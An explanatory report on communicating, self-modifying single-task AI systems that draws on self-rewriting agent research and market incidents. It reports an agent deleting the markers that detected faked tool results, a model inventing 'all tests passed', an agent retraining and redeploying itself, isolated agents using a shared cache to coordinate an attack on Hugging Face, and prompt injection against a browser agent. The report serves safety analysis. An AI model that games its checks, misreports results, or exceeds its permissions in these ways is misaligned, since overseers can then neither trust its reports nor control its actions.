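# What happens when highly capable single-task AI systems communicate and modify their own code

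## What are single-task systems, and in what ways can they communicate and change their code?

A single-task AI system does one kind of job, such as playing chess, setting prices, translating contracts or looking for bugs in software. These systems increasingly work alongside each other, with one system's output becoming another's input. Some can also change the code that controls their own behaviour or that of the systems they work with. Research on these groups draws on fields that developed separately, including finance, game theory, software engineering and the simulation of evolution.

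Much of the interest comes from the possibility of emergent behaviour, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines as behaviour that arises from the interaction of the parts and that nobody can deduce from the parts taken singly. An emergent capability is something a group of systems can do that no member can do alone. An emergent goal is an aim that predicts the group's behaviour although nobody gave that aim to any member. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with each other. Developers are therefore badly placed to notice emergent capabilities or goals.

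The running example is an imaginary retailer with three systems. A demand forecaster predicts how much of each product customers will buy next week, a price setter chooses the prices, and a code optimiser looks for ways to make the firm's software cheaper to run. Each can send messages to the other two, and the code optimiser can edit the programs of all three, including its own. The firm scores the forecaster on the error of its predictions, the price setter on profit, and the code optimiser on running costs. A rule that scores outcomes, and so represents what a system is trying to achieve, is called a utility function. None of the three utility functions refers to the other two systems.

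The price setter and the code optimiser are agents, meaning systems that choose actions over several steps to complete a task. The forecaster is closer to a plain calculation that turns sales figures into predictions. People use the term "agent" loosely, though, and Darius and colleagues apply it to anything from a heating controller to the software that drives a car.

### Three senses of "single-task"

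Engineers trained the forecaster on sales records, and it can only predict sales, just as a chess program can only choose chess moves and a protein-folding program can only predict the shape of a molecule. Its weights, the numbers inside its neural network, store what it has learned. No instruction would get the forecaster to write an email, because nothing in its weights supports that.

The price setter is narrow because the firm has given it one job. The general language model it runs on could equally well draft a lease or repair a program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus an ordinary program that builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks progress and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. It calls that program a harness, also commonly known as a scaffold. Text in the scaffold defines most of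 the role. The role also takes little work to set up, since language-model agents, unlike narrow models, often need little or no training data for the particular task (*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, 2026).

A system can also be narrow because of its permissions. It may have wide abilities, but the software around it allows only certain actions. The retailer's price setter, for example, can write only to the price table. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found limits like this at several of the firms they interviewed. One agent that helps engineers trace faults can read the live system and write bug reports but cannot change anything. Another has the same access rights as the person using it. Such limits sit outside the model, so a prompt cannot remove them, but an edit to the software that enforces them can. This is why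 the code optimiser is the system to watch in the example.

Most of the single-task agents at work in 2026 are narrow in role. Pan and colleagues studied 20 agents through interviews, in jobs ranging from insurance approvals to chemistry. Fourteen ran on an off-the-shelf model with no further training, and 17 used closed models, mostly from the leading laboratories. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, almost all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The index deliberately excludes agents that serve a single domain, so its count leans towards generality.

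The trade press article *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Some 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI application in the past year while keeping the application around it. The job stayed the same when the model changed, so it was very unlikely to be in the weights. Still, 70% of those respondents said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, so a role is tied more closely to a particular model than a line of instructions would suggest. By contrast, Upwork, a freelance marketplace, sends repeated, well-defined jobs to smaller models that it has tuned for them. None of these surveys would count the older forecasting and fraud-detection programs that never had a language model in them.

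The difference matters because a role is a weak limit. Changing a few lines of text can turn the price setter into a programmer, but no change to the forecaster's inputs could make it one. Systems that can modify one another can therefore expand what another system does without training it. Some designs do not fix roles in advance. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys frameworks in which agents take on roles during the work or create additional agents as the task grows.

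Qi and colleagues also distinguish groups whose members all run on the same model and differ mainly in their prompts from groups that mix models or give members different information and permitted actions. The first kind is simpler to build, but probably has less division of labour than the members' assigned roles suggest. For example, if the shared model misreads a certain kind of sales report, the forecasting agent and the agent that checks forecasts may both misread it.

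### How systems communicate

The most obvious way for agents to communicate is by sending messages, either as free text, with each agent's output becoming the next agent's prompt, or as records in a fixed format. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) gives examples of both. At the end of 2025, agents could connect to tools far more readily than to each other. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to tools and data. Only six, all of them business platforms, supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which covers messages between agents. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 8% of deployed agents mainly served other software, and the rest served people.

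If every system in a group of *n* can message every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links, or six at the retailer and 9,900 in a group of a hundred. A shared workspace avoids that growth because each system changes something that others later read, so they don't need direct links. Biologists named this stigmergy when they described how termites build nests, with each insect responding to what earlier ones left behind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists equivalents among language-model agents, such as shared documents, task queues and code repositories where one agent commits code and another extends it. Markets work similarly. When the retailer's price setter raises a price, customers buy less, and the drop appears in the forecaster's next batch of data without anyone sending it a message.

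Systems can use such a channel without being told that it is one. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents small arithmetic problems and a store for intermediate results. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the four agents each held half of the same problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 659838 (39) and the second those of 861298 (34). Each had to report the product of the two sums, 1326, but neither had the other's number. Each wrote its own sum to the store, found the other's when it looked again, and submitted the right answer.

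With a shared store, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 groups in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. With private stores and everything else the same, they succeeded in none. When the researchers removed one sentence from the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of groups in which one model's agents read each other's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The wording of the problems made the task easier by supplying matching names for the two halves. The result shows that information passed between agents, but not whether any agent meant to communicate.

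Abrahamsson and colleagues also describe a much larger incident. In July 2026, agents in test environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board within a week, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forbidding messages seems to do little to isolate systems that can write to any shared location.

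Systems can also share code. One system may send a program for another to run, or may read another's source code to work out what it will do. Theorists study the second case in open-source games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Code that a system receives and runs becomes part of what produces its behaviour, unlike an ordinary message to a conventional program. This distinction is less clear for language models, because plain text also directs their behaviour. Staufer and colleagues mention attacks on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in which malicious text on a web page could act as a command.

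### What systems can modify

Self-modification means that a system changes something that governs its own later behaviour. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give a compact way to write this down. They describe an agent system as

Π = (Γ, ψ, *C*, *W*)

where Γ is the architecture (the order of steps and the connections between members), ψ the underlying models, *C* the context, which includes prompts and memory, and *W* the tools. A modification is then a function *f* that takes the system Π, a record τ of what it did and some feedback *r*, and returns a new system: *f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′. Any of the four parts may differ in Π′, and they make a rough ladder from shallow to deep.

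The shallowest changes an agent can make are to its notes and instructions. Reflexion, one of the agents in the survey, writes criticisms of its failed attempts and consults them on the next try. The next level is tools. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves programs for skills it has worked out and reuses them later. The level below that is the scaffold, the code that decides what the model sees and in what order things happen. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, works mostly at this level. Changes to the model's weights go deeper still. The Self-Challenging Agent uses a single language model that alternates between setting problems and solving them, then trains on the solutions that worked.

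At the deepest level, a system changes *f*, the procedure that makes the modifications. In Gao and colleagues' scheme, a designer chooses *f*, and only Π changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes that separation by putting the part that does the task and the part that writes the modifications into one program that the system can edit in full. A change can then affect how every later change is made.

At the retailer, the code optimiser could shorten the price setter's instructions, replace the tool that looks up stock levels, reorder the price setter's steps or retrain the forecaster on last month's sales. It could also edit its own procedure to remove the test that each edit has to pass.

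People lose sight of changes as the changes go deeper. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, compares five layers of an agent on this point. Anyone can read an edited instruction, compare it with the old one and put the old one back. Memory is readable too, but a reviewer cannot tell how strongly a given note will weigh in a later decision. A change in the weights shows up only in behaviour, and it alters the thing that interprets the instructions while the instructions stay the same. Tallam turns this into a score for how hard a layer is to govern:

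*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects behaviour, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change (not the feedback *r* above), and *o* is how easily they can observe it. The small constant ε keeps the score finite. With example values, an agent's written self-description scores 0.02, its memory 0.61 and its weights 0.90.

Tallam chose the values by hand, so the scores are not measurements. They do show that notes are much harder to keep in check than instructions, a difference the ladder hides by putting both on the same rung. The five layers also leave out tools and scaffold, an awkward gap for groups of systems that edit code. Scaffold code can contain the permission checks, so a short, legible edit can remove a limit, even though the code is about as readable as any text and so seems to belong with the easy cases.

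Most firms have kept to shallow forms of self-modification. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, people wrote the prompts for 79% of deployed agents, sometimes with a language model's help, and only 9% used software that improves prompts automatically. Nearly everything known about deeper forms therefore comes from research prototypes.

### Who makes the change

A system may change because it edits itself, because another system edits it, or because people retrain it. All three could produce the same program, but they differ in who or what selected the change and by what standard.

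Gao and colleagues define an agent as self-evolving if it changes based on its own experience, the change lasts, and the agent starts at least some of the exploring or learning itself. A model that a laboratory retrains every few months on data its engineers picked does not qualify, however much it changes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that complete independence from people is still an aspiration, and they count partial cases as well. This seems sensible, since a strict test would leave very little to study.

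When the code optimiser rewrites the price setter, something outside the price setter chooses the new version, much as when engineers retrain a model. But engineers who retrain a pricing model presumably care about prices, while the code optimiser is scored on running costs. It may well accept an edit that saves computing time but makes the prices slightly worse. The weakness is different when the code optimiser edits itself, because the current version evaluates its own replacement, and a fault in that evaluation can pass into the next version.

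Communication can be a form of modification. Suppose the price setter saves one of the forecaster's messages in its memory and consults it every week. The forecaster has now changed something that governs the price setter's later behaviour, even though it has no permission to edit the price setter's code. Allowing a system to send messages to an agent with lasting memory therefore also allows it, to some degree, to modify that agent.

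### The four conditions

The retailer's situation meets four conditions. The systems are single-task, in any of the three senses. They are highly capable, which can be taken to mean that each does its job at least as well as a skilled person would. They communicate, by whatever channel. And they are self-modifying, meaning that at least one of them can change what governs its own later behaviour; the retailer's code optimiser can also change what governs the behaviour of neighbouring systems. Few studies meet all four conditions, and the main bodies of evidence each cover a different part of the situation.

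| Body of evidence | Single-task | Highly capable | Communicating | Self-modifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and pricing programs | Yes, in ability | Often, within the task | Indirectly, through prices | Little: some update what they have learned, few change their code |
| Self-rewriting coding agents | Yes, in role | Yes | Little: mostly one agent and its earlier versions | Yes, mainly the scaffold |
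| Open-source games | Yes, one game | Varies, from programs of a few lines to language models | Yes, by reading code | Rarely: a program usually stays fixed once submitted |
| Artificial life (populations of simple programs that copy and alter code) | No set task | No | Yes, through contact between programs | Yes, often each other |
| Networks of language-model agents | Yes, in role or permissions | Yes | Yes | Mostly notes and instructions |

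The entries are judgements about typical studies, and individual experiments differ from them. Agent networks most resemble the retailer. They are also the setting for the idea of patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence arises from the coordination of many less general systems. They mostly lack a member like the code optimiser, which is allowed to rewrite the others.

Adding rows together, taking the effects of communication from the trading programs and the effects of self-modification from the coding agents, would not reliably fill that gap, because the conditions can affect each other. A bad edit in a lone coding agent damages that agent, but at the retailer, a bad edit to the forecaster changes prices, which changes what customers buy. The code optimiser then uses those purchases as data when it next retrains the forecaster.

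## How does an AI system rewrite itself, and how well does it work?

The strictest design for a self-rewriting program is the Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 2003. Part of the program works on its task while another part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the program's own code, its hardware, its surroundings and its utility function. The machine may replace any of its code, including the proof search, but only once it has proved that

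E[*u* | rewrite now] > E[*u* | keep the current code and go on searching]

where *u* is utility and E means the expected value. The right-hand side counts the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small improvement doesn't qualify if it would get in the way of a larger one. If the axioms are true, no rewrite can leave the machine worse off, in expectation, by its own standard.

Such proofs are almost never available for systems like the retailer's. To prove that shorter instructions for the price setter would raise profit, the code optimiser would need axioms from which it could deduce how a model with billions of weights responds to the new text, and how customers respond to the new prices. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the simpler example of a tool that runs tests, which seems useful to a coding agent but may help in one set-up and confuse the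 model in another. They conclude that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Even with perfect axioms, some good rewrites could not be proved beneficial, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Later systems therefore test a rewrite instead of proving anything about it. They run the new version on a sample of tasks and score the results. This is much easier than proving something about the rewrite, but the score only measures how the new version did on those tasks, under that scoring method.

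### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a Python scaffold around a language model whose weights never change. The first version has only two tools, a command line and an editor that can change a file only by overwriting all of it. The system keeps an archive of every working version and repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
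2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest go on to a total of 200.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

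In the first step, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

*w* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight drops to 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only 20%. No agent with an imperfect score ever drops to zero, so the system can return to an old version that once looked unpromising.

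After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects, up from 20.0%. A human-designed agent using the same model, released in October 2024, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was probably smaller on the full benchmark because picking the top scorer on a small set of tasks partly rewards luck and fitting to those tasks.

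The edits were ordinary engineering. They let the agent view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also added a check that rejects a solution if it is empty or changes only the test files, after which the agent tries again. Another edit had the agent make several attempts and used a model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. Without the archive, each new version built on the latest working one, and SWE-bench performance reached only 23.0%. With the archive but with the original agent making every edit, it reached 39.0%, so most of the improvement did not require the editor to improve. The remaining 11-point gap to the full run is the best evidence here for the recursive part of the idea, in which a better coder makes better changes to itself. The gap may overstate this effect, since the full run cost about $22,000 and each comparison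 run about $10,000. However, 51.3% of new versions in the full run could still edit code, against 32.5% in each comparison run, which suggests that the editors did improve. Even so, almost half of the self-edits in the full run left the agent unable to edit code.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. With either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by just over one percentage point. Many of its edits may have worked around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

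Communication is the one condition of the four that these agents barely meet. A child inherits its parent's code, but separate branches of the archive do not exchange anything, whereas in the later Group-Evolving Agents they do.

### An agent that gamed its test

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated tool calls. When the conversation grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, including a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent received the maximum score of 2.0 if it used tools in every call and never imitated one.

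One agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then had nothing to find, even if the model kept inventing tool results. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the test, partly by deleting the invented tool calls from the output.

The agent could not see the functions that checked for imitation while it edited itself, and gaming was more frequent when it could see them. One edit still defeated the test, which depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. The comment beside the edit describes it as a move to a "structured format", so the agent may have defeated the test by accident while tidying its code. Either way, the archive would have favoured the edit, because a process that keeps high scorers will also keep edits that raise scores by breaking the test.

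The retailer could easily run into the same problem. If the code optimiser's score comes from a log of running costs, and the programs it edits write that log, deleting some of the logging would look like a saving.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its task and its self-editing both consist of programming. An agent that gets better at a task outside programming, such as judging scientific papers, does not get better at rewriting code as a result. The second step of the loop, in which a model proposes what to change, also stays as people wrote it.

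*Hyperagents* (March 2026) makes that step editable too, because the part of each agent that makes the edits can also rewrite itself. The part that does the task starts as a single call to a language model. The editing part receives the location of the code, the earlier results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify anything.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, roughly what the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved with machinery built for coding. The other two tasks are a better test of the idea. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as the robot learns to move. The agents practised on reward functions for walking forward and were tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.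 The table gives the median test score of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original editing part makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
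| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement. A coin flip in the right format would score about 0.5, and a fairer comparison is with the human-built reviewer, which scored 0.630. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either task. The experiment does show that an editable improver can replace the work of adapting the system by hand. In the robot task, the evolved agents also found a less obvious solution. A formula that simply rewards height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, but the evolved agents almost always wrote formulas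 that made it jump.

The researchers tested whether the system's skill at improving things carried over to a new task. They took hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots, froze their editing parts, and gave each 50 rounds to produce an agent that marks solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The best marking agents gained a median of 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the original editing part produced them. Transferring only the editing part gave 0.620, while transferring only the task part gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the editing procedure.

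That procedure had acquired a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. According to one entry, the latest reviewer accepted 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next edit set stricter conditions for acceptance. These additions are useful, but any competent engineering team would set up much the same thing early in a project. The procedure seems to have helped agents improve sooner more than it raised the scores they finally reached. With 200 rounds and a fully editable system, agents that began with the transferred skill reached 0.640 and those that began from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system began from a good marking program that people had written, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 0.561 to 0.601.

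### Editing the weights

Neither of those systems changes the language model's weights. A model's weights normally change through training, in which a mathematical procedure makes many small adjustments to reduce an error. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, blocked training and let a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights edit them by running code. In each session the model received its weights and its marked answers to practice mathematics problems. It could run itself up to 20 times, usually to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

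In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had run into the length limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. The model compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, for finished and unfinished answers. It found a direction *u* along which they differed. Its first edits, in late layers, made things worse. It then moved to layer 8 and changed two matrices there by the rule

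*W* ← *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

which removes 5% of whatever the matrix *W* writes along that direction. On 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The best result, 63.8%, came from a second version of the experiment, in which the researchers' software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The winning edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. In one example, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The edit seems to have helped more by getting the model to finish its answers than by improving its mathematics.

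In this version, the model ended five of the first eight sessions by withdrawing its edit. It submitted an edit in the other three, and two of those edits gave statistically significant gains, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues present the sequence as a model that keeps getting better, but it is closer to eight separate attempts.

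Smaller models from the same family failed. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the models with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to parts of themselves. The 4-billion model's tests showed that it could no longer solve anything, and it eventually withdrew its changes. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0%. It had tested itself only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not show that it was losing the ability to solve the others.

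The researchers also overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The intact model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, and the copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Accuracy would have reached 55.0% if the intact model had not also altered 19 healthy matrices. The researchers call this self-repair, but an intact model repairing a damaged copy is closer to the code optimiser's position at the retailer.

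One model can also edit a very different one. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes work from November 2026 by Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues. They had GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, correct a known fault in a small language model by changing its weights. This raised the small model's score on a mathematics test about sixfold. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

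### A repair that replaced the repairer

People asked for the self-modification in all of these experiments, but *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a case in which nobody did. Irregular used one model with downloadable weights for two jobs. One copy ran an application that translated plain requests into a query language, and another ran a coding agent that maintained the application. The researchers had invented the query language, so the model had never seen it, and the application initially scored 0% on the queries held back for testing.

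They told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model. It traced the problem to the shared model, trained that model further, and deployed the result. Because the application and the coding agent used the same stored weights, the new model then ran both the application and every later instance of the coding agent.

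More capable models were more likely to propose training, and did so even when neither the task nor the code hinted at it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. Access to the weights and training tools also made a proposal more likely, while a clear way to fix the fault in the application's own code made it less likely.

An agent can do all this without seeking to change itself. Further training is a sensible response when a model doesn't know a language, and the instruction specified a result without restricting the method. Permission to train and permission to deploy are each reasonable for a maintenance job, but together they allowed the agent to replace itself.

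In further tests, Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. This kind of modification could also remove a refusal the model had learned, so safeguards may not last. Both changes reached every service that used the model. This case is closer to the retailer case than the self-rewriting coding agents are, because two systems with separate roles affected each other, although they did so through shared weights and exchanged no messages.

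### What limits the gains

A self-rewriting system can improve only as far as its test can tell better versions from worse ones. If an agent solves a proportion *p* of *N* independent tasks, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

For an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks, the standard error of the score is about 6 percentage points. Many useful edits improve the score by less than that, so the system will sometimes choose a harmful change over a helpful one. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

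A larger sample also doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The paper-review score in *Hyperagents* counts agreement with past decisions, so an agent that copied the reviewers' prejudices would score well. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that an agent's skill at coding tasks is a good indicator of its ability to improve itself. This is plausible for programming, and it has some support, since performance dropped when the original agent made every edit.

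Better tests take more money, computation and time. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing each of 80 children on four times as many tasks would cost about $112,000, before paying for any edits. In the 100-round hyperagent runs on papers and robots, testing took about 60% of the 84 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Test speed also affected the weight-editing results. In an early session with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, each test was slow, and the model managed five comparisons and withdrew its edit. With a limit of 4,096, it managed 15 and found an edit that worked. Mathematics problems are quick to mark, but the retailer would need days of real sales to learn whether a new pricing rule was better, and a bad rule would lose money in the meantime.

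The last limit is that these systems cannot edit every part of their setup. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents are both built around a frozen language model, and neither can change its tasks or its scoring. In most of the hyperagent experiments, the rule for picking parents was also fixed. When the researchers made that rule editable, starting from random choice, the average score across papers and robots was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for purely random choice and 0.532 for the rule designed by people. These differences were small enough to be chance. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the scoring never changed. The hyperagents paper therefore does not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

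Making more of the system editable might raise that ceiling, but the fixed parts also protect the results. An agent that could edit its own scoring could get a high score much more easily that way than by doing the task well. Scoring is harder to keep fixed in a group of systems. Even if the retailer locked the code that calculates the price setter's profit, the test would still change whenever the code optimiser changed the forecaster, because the price setter's profit depends on the forecasts it receives.

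## What can go wrong when single-task systems interact, even with fixed code?

Two systems can do damage together even if neither changes and each does exactly what its owner set it up to do. This happened on Amazon in 2011 with two pricing programs that each performed a single multiplication.

### A $23 million book about flies

A biology lab wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes tracking the prices of the new copies daily and working out the rules behind them.

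Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price is *b* on one day, then on the next day it is

*b*′ = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* ≈ 1.268*b*

The 1.268 is the loop gain, the factor that multiplies a change each time it goes round a feedback loop. A change grows if the loop gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. At 1.268, the price doubled about every three days.

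Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If so, it would have to buy the book from profnath to fill an order, so it needed a markup. A 27% markup is ordinary, but because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any markup above about 0.17% (1/0.9983 is roughly 1.0017) would have pushed the prices up without limit. Neither seller could have discovered this by inspecting its own program.

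The prices fit these rules almost to the dollar. Starting from $1,730,045.91 for profnath's copy, the rules put bordeebook's at about $2.2 million, and two rounds later at $3,536,674. The price Eisen saw at that point was $3,536,675.57. The number of rounds between any two of bordeebook's prices is

*n* = ln(*b*<sub>end</sub> / *b*<sub>start</sub>) / ln(1.268)

which gives ten rounds from the first sighting to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Nobody recorded where the climb began. If it began at $134.97, the price bordeebook returned to afterwards, it took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day.

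The climb ended on April 19, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much, so its rule was still running. The reset lowered the price but may not have changed the loop gain, the factor by which each round of repricing multiplied the prices.

These single-task programs communicated only by reading each other's public prices. They were not at all capable and did not modify themselves. A price cap would have stopped them, and more sophisticated systems might avoid such an obvious mistake.

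### The 2010 flash crash

The trading programs on US financial markets in May 2010 were far more sophisticated. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual trades to study trading on May 6 in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Over the next 13 minutes the E-mini fell 5.1%. An automatic five-second trading pause interrupted the fall, and the price rose 6.4% in the following 23 minutes. Meanwhile, the disruption spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

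The selling program sold more when trading was heavy, but heavy trading doesn't always mean that the market can absorb more sales. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official investigation's finding that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds just before the pause, about 49% of the total. These firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were mostly passing the same contracts to one another, so their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Under a 9% rule, those 27,000 contracts of trading would still lead the program to sell roughly another 2,400.

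The records don't support the conclusion, which many people drew, that the fast traders caused the crash. In the three days before the crash, about 15 fast-trading accounts handled 34% of the volume, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the second-by-second relationship between the fast traders' holdings and the price hardly changed while the price was falling. The slower market makers did change their behaviour.

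Every day, the fast traders took the last contracts on offer at one price just before the price moved. On the days before the crash, they bought 58% of the last 100 contracts that buyers took at a price before it rose, compared with 34% of all contracts bought by accepting a seller's offer. In a calm market, this makes prices change slightly sooner, but when a large seller is pushing the price down, it pushes the price down further. The 2014 version of the paper concludes that the fast traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The version published in 2017 is more cautious about their contribution but reports that they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further.

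The role of the large seller is also in dispute. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the selling program never placed orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were of that kind.

Whoever is right about the seller, the fast traders' programs seem to have followed the same pattern on May 6 as on May 3, with very different consequences. Just before the pause, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, so each sale could move the price much further. The loop gain can therefore change even when the code doesn't, because it also depends on the surroundings. Anyone who tested these programs for a week in a calm market would have learned little about how they would behave together with so few buy orders.

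### Bots that undo each other's edits

A loop can also go on indefinitely without growing, as when two programs keep undoing each other's work. Wikipedia has many bots, small programs that make routine edits, and its public edit history makes them easy to study. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often 1,549 bots reverted one another in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. A bot reverts another by restoring an earlier version of a page, which removes the other bot's edit.

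| Wikipedia edition | Average number of times a bot reverted other bots over the ten years |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 185 |
| English | 105 |
| German | 24 |

Human editors of the English edition reverted each other only three times on average. Bots also made far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so this comparison exaggerates how prone they were to conflict. But bots reverted each other more slowly, typically about a month apart, and the reverts were more evenly split between the two sides. Some pairs continued for years.

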